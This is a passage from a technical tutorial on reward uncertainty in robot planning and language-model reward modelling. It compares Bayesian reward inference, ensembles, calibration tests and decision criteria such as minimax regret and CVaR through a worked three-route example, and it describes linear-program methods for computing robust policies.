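Planning with one proposed reward can take hours for a video game. Bayesian REX, the method introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), avoids this planning by using ranked demonstrations. It only has to add up each demonstration's predicted reward and use the Bradley–Terry formula to check how well the totals match the ranking.

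It first trains a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 numerical features. The training tasks include predicting the next screen, the player's action, the time between two screens, and the ranking. It then freezes the features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them, so only the 64 weights remain uncertain. Because it can total each demonstration's features in advance, testing a proposed set of weights takes only a few multiplications.

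Drawing 100,000 posterior samples from 12 demonstrations (66 pairs) took about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample. Policies trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In Enduro, the policy scored 488 when trained on the mean reward and 135 when trained on the most likely reward, though the most likely reward gave slightly better results in two other games.

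The older method clearly outperformed Bayesian REX in small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking.

The samples also give a range of predicted returns for any policy. Brown and colleagues compared partly trained policies with a "no-op" policy that never acts. In Breakout, they also included the policy trained on the most likely reward.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | Actual score |
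|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, no-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, no-op | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

The no-op policy scores well on the mean because its runs are so long, almost 100,000 steps in Beam Rider, that even a tiny positive reward per step adds up, which is the harmful case of the added constant. The 5th percentile reveals this problem in Beam Rider. But in Breakout, the policy that actually played best has by far the lowest 5th percentile, because no demonstration had scored above 32 and the policy's behaviour was unfamiliar. A wide posterior indicates missing evidence rather than bad behaviour. When the researchers added one run of each suspect policy to the ranking, the good policy's 5th percentile rose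 to 289.1 and the no-op policy's fell to −13.5.

### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

Reward models for language have far too many parameters for full posterior sampling. Developers often train an ensemble of several reward models instead and use the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes three versions. The one that takes the least compute puts 20 small output networks, or heads, on one frozen language model. Another trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights throughout the model. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one model and scores each response 20 times with different parts of the final layer switched off at random.

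An ensemble has no explicit prior, so its members' random initial weights serve as one. If no comparison gives information about quietness, training barely changes the weights for it, and the members still disagree about it about as much as they did at the start. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises each head for moving away from its initial weights. It also pulls the scores towards zero, so that differences in the members' overall score level aren't mistaken for uncertainty. Ensembles are easy to build and make no assumption about the posterior's shape, but members that share a flaw will agree on a wrong score.

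A Bayesian last layer also freezes the language model, but calculates the uncertainty of the final weights instead of training many copies. Let z be the vector of features for a response. The weights start with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1/λ, and after training, the variance of the response's score is approximately

zᵀ H⁻¹ z, with H = λI + Σ k · (z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all comparisons. The factor k is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that A wins. It is ¼ for an even match and falls towards zero for a foregone conclusion.

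If we apply this to the robot with λ = 1, the three answers move the mean weight on smoothness from 0 to 0.88 and reduce its variance from 1 to 0.62. The weight on quietness keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1, as it should. *RewardUQ* drops the factor k so that updates take less computation. In this example, that would give a variance of 0.25, which overstates how much three answers can establish.

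Hahami and colleagues favour the last-layer method because it needs only one pass through the language model and yields a normal distribution that later formulas can use directly. However, if the frozen features do not distinguish two responses, the method gives both the same score with zero uncertainty about the difference, as does an ensemble of heads.

### Scores with a spread

A distributional reward model outputs a range of scores for each piece of behaviour. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents one for datasets in which some runs appear in far fewer comparisons than others. It uses a Beta distribution to model the probability that a run beats an average one, with one parameter for the run's wins and another for its losses. If the prior is uniform, a run that wins 3 of 4 comparisons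 has an estimated probability of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18. For a run that wins 30 of 40, the estimate is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.07.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training ignores this difference and would give an infinite score to a run that never lost a comparison. Xu and colleagues avoid infinite scores by combining the Beta distribution with the Bradley–Terry formula. But they fit the Beta distribution to the same comparisons, so the evidence is counted twice and the result is not a true posterior.

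*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts quantiles of the rating a response will receive. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each point the rating is above the prediction and 0.1 for each point it is below, so the best prediction is one that 90 percent of ratings fall below. The quantiles divide the rating scale into bands, and neighbouring bands together form an interval.

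Pan and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the training data to decide how many bands to include. They count how many bands the interval needs to cover each of these ratings. With 999 ratings and a target of 90 percent, they take the 900th smallest count and use it for every new response. This step, called conformal calibration, guarantees at least 90 percent coverage on average, even if the quantiles are poor. The guarantee requires new responses to resemble the calibration data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that policy training may break this condition. Coverage can also fall below 90 percent for some kinds of response, because the intervals could be too wide for ordinary questions and too narrow for rare ones.

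The spread in a quantile model also means something different from the spread in a posterior. It includes disagreement between raters, as does the spread that Siththaranjan and colleagues learn, and the quantile loss does not force the interval to widen for a response unlike any in training.

### Testing the stated uncertainty

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what people choose. To test this, developers group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and calculate

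expected calibration error = Σ (share of comparisons in the group) × |observed win rate − average prediction|.

Suppose a model predicts 90 percent for 600 comparisons and is right in 84 percent of them. For another 400, it predicts 60 percent and is right in 58 percent. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.044. A model that predicts 50 percent for everything would have a calibration error of zero if we count each pair in both orders, so calibration alone doesn't make a model useful.

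Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the miscalibration to training labels that record only the winner, so a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference get the same label. They recommend recording annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and recorded probabilities. The usual logarithmic loss can also use such labels, so most of the benefit should come from the labels rather than the Brier score.

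Calibrated probabilities still don't separate an even match from ignorance. For that, we have to check whether errors are more common where the stated uncertainty is greater. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval and calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Its ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2 F) − CF / (F + 0.2 T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. A model with 800 correct predictions, 500 of them confident, and 200 incorrect ones, 40 of them confident, scores 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.48.

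None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* had the best result on this score in every case. The Bayesian last layer did best in most cases, but the ensemble of heads did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs than when they started from a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The methods differed little in calibration, perhaps because the researchers had excluded badly calibrated settings when tuning them.

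Pan and colleagues used a different test. They ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty, then measured how well that method's predictions matched the dataset's ratings on the more certain half. (In UltraFeedback, an AI model gave the ratings.) The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
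| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Dropout and ensembles did only modestly better than choosing at random. The new method also beat the best earlier ones by only a small margin on two of the three datasets, and the test can't isolate the reason for its lead. Each method made its own predictions and chose its own half of the responses, so a high figure may reflect better predictions, better uncertainty estimates or a half with more varied ratings. Neither comparison involved training a policy, so neither shows which method best prevents overoptimisation.

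Held-out comparisons can also miss uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove. If every run in the training and test sets is equally quiet, the test cannot detect a reward model's unjustified confidence that people love silence. A stricter check withholds a whole kind of behaviour from training, then tests whether the stated uncertainty rises when that behaviour appears. *RewardUQ* partly does this by training on one collection of comparisons and testing on another, but both consist of responses to chat prompts.

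## Choosing what to optimise: the average, the worst case, regret or tail risk

Each policy has a list of returns, one for each reward hypothesis in the posterior. The designer has to choose a criterion that turns this list into a single score.

Some policies can be ruled out before that decision. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. This principle rules out tossing a coin between the shortcut and the detour, because the mixed route has a higher return under A, B and C, but it doesn't rule out any of the three routes.

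### Four scores for three routes

In the table, best(R) is the highest return that any available policy earns under hypothesis R.

| Criterion | Score of policy π | Shortcut | Mixed route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ P(R) · return(π, R) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Worst case | min over R of return(π, R) | −20 | −6 | 1 |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | max over R of [best(R) − return(π, R)] | 21 | 7 | 9 |
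| CVaR at level 0.8 | Average return over the worst 20 percent of the posterior | −7 | −1 | 1 |

The shortcut has the best average, the detour has the best worst case and CVaR, and the mixed route has the lowest maximum regret. The worst case and maximum regret require only a list of hypotheses, while the average and CVaR also require a probability for each hypothesis.

The best returns are 10 under A, 6 under B and 1 under C, so the mixed route's regrets are 3, 2 and 7, the detour's are 9, 5 and 0, and the shortcut's are 0, 0 and 21. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition for sets of environments that may also differ in their transition probabilities and starting states.

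CVaR needs some care when there are only a few hypotheses. C fills only half of the worst 20 percent, so the other half comes from B, the next-worst hypothesis. For the shortcut, this gives (0.1 × (−20) + 0.1 × 6) / 0.2 = −7. In their method for Bayesian robust optimisation, BROIL, Brown and colleagues use a formula that does this splitting automatically:

CVaR_α = max over σ of [σ − E[max(σ − return, 0)] / (1 − α)].

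For the shortcut, the best σ is 6, and the result is 6 − 2.6/0.2 = −7.

The choice of fraction affects which route has the highest CVaR. In this example, it is the detour for fractions up to one third, the mixed route for fractions between one third and two thirds, and the shortcut for larger fractions. The average over the worst 10 percent is the same as the worst case here, and the average over all 100 percent is the ordinary average.

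BROIL keeps the fraction fixed and maximises a blend of the two scores:

λ · average + (1 − λ) · CVaR.

With CVaR over the worst 20 percent, the detour scores highest when λ is below 0.345, the mixed route when λ is between 0.345 and 0.857, and the shortcut when λ is above 0.857.

### Splitting the choice

A robot can reduce its maximum regret further by choosing its route at random. Suppose it takes the mixed route with probability 9/13 and the detour with probability 4/13. Its regret is 4.85 under A, 2.92 under B and 4.85 under C, so its maximum regret falls from 7 to 4.85. No other combination of the three routes does better. A manufacturer could get the same result by sending 692 of its 1,000 robots along the mixed route and the rest along the detour.

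Manski studies a planner who has to divide a population between two treatments, A and B. All the planner knows is that A's average benefit lies between L_A and U_A, and B's between L_B and U_B. If either treatment could be the better one, the share that minimises maximum regret is

share given B = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

If a robot's only options are the shortcut, which returns between −20 and 10, and the detour, which always returns 1, the formula gives the detour a share of 21/30, or 70 percent. Maximum regret is then 6.3. Manski defends splitting because it limits both possible errors, whereas giving everyone the same treatment avoids one error but risks the full loss from the other.

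A worst-case planner doesn't split in Manski's problem because both treatments could have their lowest benefits at once. It picks the treatment with the higher minimum benefit. Splitting doesn't improve the average, the worst case or CVaR for the three routes either.

### Why CVaR and not value at risk

Value at risk (VaR), an older measure from finance, is the highest return that a policy reaches with probability at least α. At level 0.8, it is 6 for the shortcut, 4 for the mixed route and 1 for the detour. A designer who used it would choose the shortcut, even if the damage under C were −20,000 instead of −20, because VaR at this level leaves out any disaster with a probability below 20 percent.

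Brown and colleagues also object that VaR is not "coherent". Coherence requires, among other things, that two risks together never look worse than the sum of the two measured separately. Suppose a robot has two unrelated tasks, each with an 8 percent chance that the true reward makes its behaviour worth −10 instead of 0. At level 0.9, each task has a VaR of 0, so both look safe. But there is a 15 percent chance that at least one goes wrong, so the VaR of the two together is −10, worse than the sum of 0. The CVaR is −8 for each task and −10.6 for both together, which is better than the sum of −16.

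The remaining objection to VaR is that finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. CVaR is easier to optimise because mixing two policies never gives a lower CVaR than the corresponding average of their separate CVaRs. A search that keeps improving CVaR therefore can't get stuck at a policy that is only locally best, and a linear program can find the best policy overall.

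### The missing zero point

Suppose we add 25 points to every route's return under hypothesis C. The shortcut is now worth 5 under C, the mixed route 19 and the detour 26. The detour is still the best route under C, by the same margin as before. But the worst cases of the three routes are now 5, 4 and 1, so a worst-case planner switches from the detour to the shortcut. CVaR over the worst 20 percent is now 5.5, 4 and 1, so a planner using CVaR makes the same switch. The averages all rise by 2.5 and the regrets stay the same, so planners using either of those keep their original choice.

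Such constants matter in practice because comparisons don't determine a reward's overall level. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the minimum and median of an ensemble's scores are meaningless if its reward models have different levels for the same prompt.

In an appendix to their paper on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards need a reference point". They show that if we give one option a score of zero under every hypothesis, a worst-case planner will choose it unless some other option is better under every hypothesis. The table shows each route's worst case after we subtract a reference return under each hypothesis.

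| What counts as zero | Shortcut | Mixed route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −20 | −6 | 1 | Detour |
| The shortcut's return | 0 | −3 | −9 | Shortcut |
| The mixed route's return | −14 | 0 | −6 | Mixed route |
| The detour's return | −21 | −7 | 0 | Detour |
| The best return for that hypothesis | −21 | −7 | −9 | Mixed route |

The last row contains the negatives of the maximum regrets. Minimax regret is therefore a worst-case rule applied to each return minus the best achievable return under the same hypothesis.

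### Choosing a reference on purpose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One sets the value of the starting state to zero under every hypothesis, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. This is sensible for a robot on a lawn but not for a car on a motorway. Another uses the average features of the training map, so the robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered in training. This reference worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

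The other reference was the logarithm of Σ exp(return) over all possible routes. For the three routes, it equals 10.05, 6.13 and 1.00 under A, B and C. These values are almost the same as the best returns of 10, 6 and 1, so this repair comes close to minimax regret.

A demonstrator can also serve as the reference. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small grid of white and red cells. The robot saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells to the exit, and drew 2,000 reward hypotheses from the posterior. When it maximised the CVaR of its own return, it cut through a red cell, because under some hypotheses white cells also carried a penalty and a shorter path reduced the total. When it maximised the CVaR of its return minus the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells completely. The demonstrator had also crossed white cells, so much of their penalty cancelled out, but it had never entered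 a red cell, so nothing offset the penalty for doing so.

For language models, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) optimises the worst case, across plausible rewards, of the difference between the policy's score and a fixed reference policy's score. If that worst case is positive, the new policy is better than the reference policy under every plausible reward. *Helping or Herding?* instead sets the zero point during reward model training, by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Scores of 5 and 3 then move towards 1 and −1. The zero point becomes roughly the average quality of the responses people compared, so it depends on which responses the developers collected.

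### Units that may not match

Even with a shared zero point, two hypotheses may use different units. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, an online essay about an agent unsure of its own values, points out that adding a constant to all of one hypothesis's values doesn't change which option has the best average, but multiplying them can. Doubling the returns under C moved the best average from the shortcut to the mixed route. It also raises the shortcut's maximum regret to 42 and the mixed route's to 14, so the detour, still at 9, now has the lowest.

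The noise in people's comparisons can provide a common unit only for the things they compared, and they never compared anything with the unfamiliar ground.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a companion essay, examines ways to put hypotheses on a common scale. The simplest, min-max, scores the worst policy under each hypothesis 0 and the best 1. The mixed route scores 0.67 under A, 0.60 under B and 0.67 under C. The averages are 0.90 for the shortcut, 0.65 for the mixed route and 0.10 for the detour. The shortcut leads by a wide margin because losing 21 points under C now counts no more than gaining 9 under A.

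Min-max scaling has an advantage over scaling by the average or the variance, because duplicating a policy doesn't change the scale. But the scale depends on policies so bad that nobody would choose them. Suppose the robot could also drive off a pier, for a return of −90 under A and B and −20 under C. After scaling, the differences between the ordinary routes under A and B almost disappear, and the mixed route becomes the best on average, at 0.94 against 0.90.

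A commenter on the essay suggested giving one dollar the same value under every hypothesis. Similarly, a robot's designer could decide that a minute's delay always subtracts one point. This makes the units concrete, but it fails for a hypothesis under which people hardly mind delay, because everything else they care about would get an enormous score.

### The case for averaging

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, present the main argument for averaging, which comes from decision theory. If a person's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, they act as if maximising an average of utilities under some set of probabilities. Any rule that doesn't imply probabilities will violate at least one of those conditions in some situation. Anderson and Zachary study planning for energy infrastructure, and they accept that some of the conditions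 may not suit it.

A defender of averaging can also say that −20 should already include how much people dislike the damage, so extra caution would count that dislike twice. I find this persuasive only when the number is reliable, and nobody has asked people about the ground in question. Designers can also average a curved function of the return, so that large losses count for more. With an exponential curve, the result ranges from the ordinary average to the worst case, and Hahami and colleagues derive a score for language model responses from the same idea.

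Under minimax regret, adding an option that the robot doesn't choose can change its choice among the others, which violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a fourth route becomes available, with returns of −10 under A and B and 5 under C. Its maximum regret is 20, so the robot doesn't take it. But the new route raises the best return under C from 1 to 5, which raises the mixed route's maximum regret from 7 to 11. The detour's maximum regret stays at 9, so a robot choosing among single routes switches from the mixed route to the detour.

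*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar case, in which a player is indifferent between three actions until one is removed, and then strictly prefers one of the remaining two. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner is choosing between companies' projects, a company could exploit this dependence on which options are available by submitting a proposal it doesn't expect to win. A worst-case rule doesn't have this problem.

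The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) answers it with the economist Amartya Sen's argument that we can't judge a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context. It adds that if only one option minimises maximum regret, no other option dominates it. For robots and language models, I think two practical difficulties are more serious. A software update that adds an action could change what the system does elsewhere, and nobody knows the best possible response to a prompt under each hypothesis. Measuring returns against a fixed reference policy avoids both difficulties.

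### The case for regret over the worst case

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward. It also provides a guarantee, because if a policy's maximum regret is 7, no other policy can beat it by more than 7, whichever hypothesis is true.

In their test problems, each reward lies between a lower and an upper bound, independently of the others. Since visit frequencies are never negative, every policy does worst when all rewards are at their lower bounds. A worst-case planner therefore uses only the lower bounds and treats a reward between −5 and −4 exactly like one between −5 and 100, whereas minimax regret uses both bounds.

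Regan and Boutilier compared the two criteria on 20 random problems, asking questions that progressively narrowed the bounds on the reward. The policies that minimised maximum regret had much lower regret under the true reward than the worst-case policies. However, the researchers drew the true rewards at random, so the worst case was rarely close to the truth.

Anderson and Zachary describe another weakness of the worst-case rule. Suppose that, under a fourth hypothesis, the robot should not have gone out at all, and the shortcut scores −100, the mixed route −100.1 and the detour −100.2. A worst-case planner then chooses the shortcut to gain a tenth of a point. This hypothesis has almost no effect on the choice under minimax regret, because it gives the three routes such similar scores.

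They also simulated choices between three options under two equally likely scenarios, with costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by the worst case gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost gave 0.325, the best possible result when the probabilities are known. Minimax regret therefore raised the average cost only slightly in this setting.

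Both minimax rules depend heavily on which hypotheses the designer includes. Anderson and Zachary show that with n continuous decision variables, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the solution. In the 9-to-4 mixture, A and C alone set the proportions, and B could vary slightly without changing them. A designer who avoids choosing probabilities may therefore make an equally arbitrary choice of hypotheses.

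Sampling from a posterior does not remove this dependence. A planner that draws ten hypotheses has a 35 percent chance of missing C, in which case the shortcut has the best worst case. With 100 draws, the planner almost never misses C. CVaR and the average converge as the sample grows, but the worst case can keep falling as less likely hypotheses enter the sample.

### Too much caution

A robot that considers only the worst case may do nothing useful. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. In the three-route problem, such a robot takes the detour, which earns 4.8 points a trip less on average than the shortcut, even though A or B is true with 90 percent probability.

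The usual reply is that designers can choose how cautious to be. Brown and colleagues tested their blend on a factory machine with four stages of ageing. At each stage, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 reward hypotheses and used CVaR over the worst 1 percent.

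With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts at the second and third stages and always replaced them at the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst outcomes with a small loss in average return.

This answers the objection about over-caution only if someone can choose λ and the fraction sensibly. Neither has a natural value, and changing the units of one hypothesis changes the effect of both. The blend also doesn't help a robot recognise that something unfamiliar might be good, because the robot needs more evidence for that.

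### Varied behaviour as a response to doubt

Reward uncertainty can also be a reason to try different things. An ordinary average always has a best policy that gives the same response every time, even when people might want several different ones. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose scoring a set of n responses together. For each reward hypothesis, they take the score of the best response in the set, and then average over the hypotheses:

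E over R and y₁, …, yₙ of [max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ))].

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast without saying what kind. The user wants a funny one with probability 0.6, a sentimental one with probability 0.3 and one in verse with probability 0.1. A response scores 1 if it is the right kind and 0 otherwise. A model that maximises the average always writes a funny toast. With n = 2, the best policy under the new criterion writes a funny toast two thirds of the time, a sentimental one a third of the time and never one in verse. With n = 4, it writes a funny toast 51 percent of the time, a sentimental one 38 percent and one in verse 11 percent.

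With n = 2, the chance that at least one of the two toasts is the right kind rises from 60 to 70 percent, but a single toast is right 50 percent of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues say their method produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This is true when all the hypotheses are equally probable, as in their first theorem, because each kind of toast then has the same average score. In the wedding example, variety lowers the expected reward if the user sees only one response.

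In one experiment, they trained a language model on mathematics problems with eight judges, each of which rewarded a particular answer. Six, three or one of the judges rewarded the right answer, depending on the version of the experiment, and the model had no information about which. Their method withstood this noise better than ordinary training. It also did better than two cautious alternatives, one that used the lowest of the eight scores and one that used their average minus the standard deviation.

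These alternatives were badly suited to the task. At least two of the eight judges were always wrong, so no answer could satisfy them all and the lowest score was always 0. When three judges were right, the correct answer scored 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.11 under the other rule, which is lower than the score of an answer that no judge accepted. Wrong answers also did no harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where caution is most useful.

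Taking the best of several attempts makes sense only if a person or a test can discard the bad ones before they do damage. If we score the shortcut and the detour as a set, the better route scores 10 under A, 6 under B and 1 under C, an average of 7.9. This calculation leaves out the −20, but a robot that tried both routes would still have crossed the ground.

### Which criterion to use

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
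|---|---|
| Mistakes are small and reversible, and the probabilities are credible, as for most vacuuming robots | Average |
| Some hypotheses involve serious damage, and the probabilities are roughly right | A blend of the average and CVaR, relative to a known safe policy |
| Nobody can defend any probabilities, but the hypotheses and available policies are well understood | Minimax regret |
| A mistake could be catastrophic, and a safe fallback exists | Worst case, relative to the fallback |
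| A language model has an acceptable reference policy but its reward scores have no fixed zero | Average, CVaR or worst case of the improvement over the reference policy |
| Someone can choose from several harmless attempts | The best-of-n score of GX-Chen and colleagues |

Designers can often avoid arguing over the criterion by first scoring the policies under several criteria. If one policy does well on all of them, the choice of criterion hardly matters. If the criteria favour different policies, the designer can add a constant to the returns under one hypothesis and see whether the chosen policy changes. If it does, the criterion needs a reference point. Doubling the returns under one hypothesis tests whether the choice depends on the units. If doubling them changes the robot's route, a better estimate of the possible damage may be more useful than further debate about how cautious to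 be.

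## Computing a robust policy: linear programs and policy gradients

A designer choosing among three routes can score every policy by hand. Regan and Boutilier's server problem has 90 states and 10 actions. That gives 10⁹⁰ policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given state, so an algorithm has to find a good one without listing them all.

### Planning as a linear program

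A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard software finds the best solution reliably, even with thousands of unknowns. Planning takes this form if the unknowns are the visit frequencies u(s, a). The objective is the return, Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a). The constraints make sure that some policy could actually produce the frequencies. None may be negative, and for each state s′,

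Σₐ u(s′, a) = P(start in s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · u(s, a),

where the second sum runs over all states s and actions a. The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals.

For example, suppose a machine starts new and is old after one step. It then stays old until its owner replaces the worn parts, which makes it new again. With γ = 0.9, if the owner never replaces the parts, the visit frequencies are 1 for the new machine and 9 for running the old one. If the owner always replaces them when the machine is old, the frequencies are 5.26 for the new machine and 4.74 for replacing parts in the old one. The frequencies halfway between these are 3.13 for the new machine, 4.5 for running the old one and 2.37 for replacing its parts. They also satisfy the constraints and correspond to an owner who replaces the parts of an old machine 2.37 / (4.5 + 2.37)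 = 34 percent of the time.

### Minimax regret as a game

Regan and Boutilier treat minimax regret as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary picks a reward function and a rival policy that make the designer's choice look as bad as possible. The adversary can use any reward that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as a lower and an upper bound on each entry. A policy's regret is always largest at a corner of this set. But with 10 states, 5 actions and separate bounds on all 50 rewards, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a quadrillion. The algorithm therefore collects the adversary's moves one at a time:

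1. A master program finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against the rewards and rivals collected so far. This is the planning program with a new objective, which is to minimise a number δ. For each collected pair, the rival's return minus the policy's return must be at most δ.
2. A subproblem searches all the allowed rewards for the reward and rival that give this policy the most regret.
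3. If that regret is no more than δ, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new pair to the collection and returns to step 1.

On the three-route problem, the loop ends in the third round.

| Round | Policy | Regret against the collected pairs (δ) | Largest regret the adversary can find | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shortcut (an arbitrary start) | 0 | 21 | Hypothesis C, detour |
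| 2 | Detour | 0 | 9 | Hypothesis A, shortcut |
| 3 | Mixed route 9 times in 13, otherwise detour | 4.85 | 4.85 | None |

The minimax regret always lies between δ and the largest regret the adversary can find for the current policy, so a designer can stop early and still know how much a better policy could reduce the maximum regret. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between these bounds shrank fastest in the early rounds.

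If the list of hypotheses is short, the designer can skip the loop, find the best return under each hypothesis by ordinary planning, and then solve one linear program that limits the regret under every hypothesis to δ. The loop is for sets of rewards with too many corners to list.

### Why planning backwards fails, and what takes the time

Ordinary planning often uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end one step at a time. This also works for the worst-case criterion, but Regan and Boutilier point out that for regret it gives the adversary too much power, because the adversary could choose a different reward at each step.

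Suppose a robot meets two patches of the same unfamiliar ground. Crossing a patch gives a reward of 4 under one hypothesis and −6 under another, and going round it gives 0. If the robot crosses one patch and goes round the other, its regret is 4 under the first hypothesis and 6 under the second, so its maximum regret is 6. A step-by-step calculation assigns a regret of 6 to the patch it crosses and 4 to the patch it avoids, for a total of 10, as if the same ground were harmful in one place and good in the other. Going round both patches has a regret of 8 by this calculation, so it looks better, although its true maximum regret is also 8, which is higher than 6.

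The adversary's search is the slow part of the algorithm. The adversary has to choose the reward and the rival policy together, and the rival's return multiplies one by the other, so the problem is not linear. Regan and Boutilier avoid the multiplication by using a yes-or-no variable for each action the rival could take in each state. Programs with many such variables are hard to solve, and in their tests the exact method was practical only for small problems. The master program, by comparison, takes about as long as ordinary planning.

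They also tried letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which makes the search linear again. The rival's value is then unreliable, but the reward found with it is still allowed, so the algorithm keeps that reward and finds the best rival for it by ordinary planning. The error in the minimax regret was well under 10 percent on average, and each computation for the server problem took less than three seconds. However, the approximate search can miss the worst reward, so the computed regret may be too low, and the designer can no longer promise that no other policy would beat the chosen one by more than that amount.

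### Listing the possible rivals

A rival policy matters only if it is best for at least one allowed reward. On Alice's training map, the dirt route is best if the reward for grass is below −1, and the grass route is best if it is above −1. With several unknown rewards, the space of possible rewards divides into many flat-sided regions, each with its own best policy.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find the possible rivals by moving from region to region. Their algorithm calculates the sides of the current region, plans for a reward just beyond each side, and records the resulting policy if it is new. An earlier method, πWitness, checked each candidate against every policy found so far, so it slowed down as the list grew. Oh and Kim's algorithm does the same amount of work for each policy, however long the list is.

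The list can still be very long. In Oh and Kim's tests with 64 states and 5 actions, the list averaged 1,252 policies when the reward depended on three unknown numbers and 10,697 when it depended on four. An approximate version follows random straight lines through the space of rewards and stops before the list is complete. With four unknowns, it came within 1 percent of the minimax regret in 33 seconds, after finding 842 policies. πWitness did not get that close within 20 minutes. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that the general problem is NP-hard.

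A designer might also prepare more than one policy. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* considers cases where someone will identify the right hypothesis just before the system starts work. If our robot can prepare only one route, the mixed route has the lowest maximum regret, at 7. If it can prepare two, the shortcut and the detour reduce this to 0, because the shortcut is best under both A and B. The paper's algorithm searches over ways to group hypotheses that will share a policy, and discards a partial grouping once its regret is sure to exceed the best result so far. In the paper's benchmarks, the largest fall in regret came from adding a second policy, which often brought regret close to zero. When the reward is uncertain, this helps only if someone can find out which reward is true before the robot sets off.

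### The average and the tail in one program

Brown and colleagues showed that BROIL's blend of the average and CVaR needs neither a loop nor an adversary. Let vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) · Rᵢ(s, a) be the policy's return under sampled reward Rᵢ, which has probability pᵢ. The program chooses the visit frequencies, a cut-off σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each hypothesis to maximise

λ · Σ pᵢvᵢ + (1 − λ) · [σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)],

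subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − vᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0 and the constraints on visit frequencies. Everything in it is linear. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the shortfall term. With a plus, the program could raise its score without limit by increasing the shortfalls.)

The best cut-off for the mixed route's CVaR over the worst 20 percent is 4. The returns under A and B are at least 4, so their shortfalls are 0. The return under C is −6, so its shortfall is 10. CVaR is therefore 4 − 0.1 × 10 / 0.2 = −1, as before.

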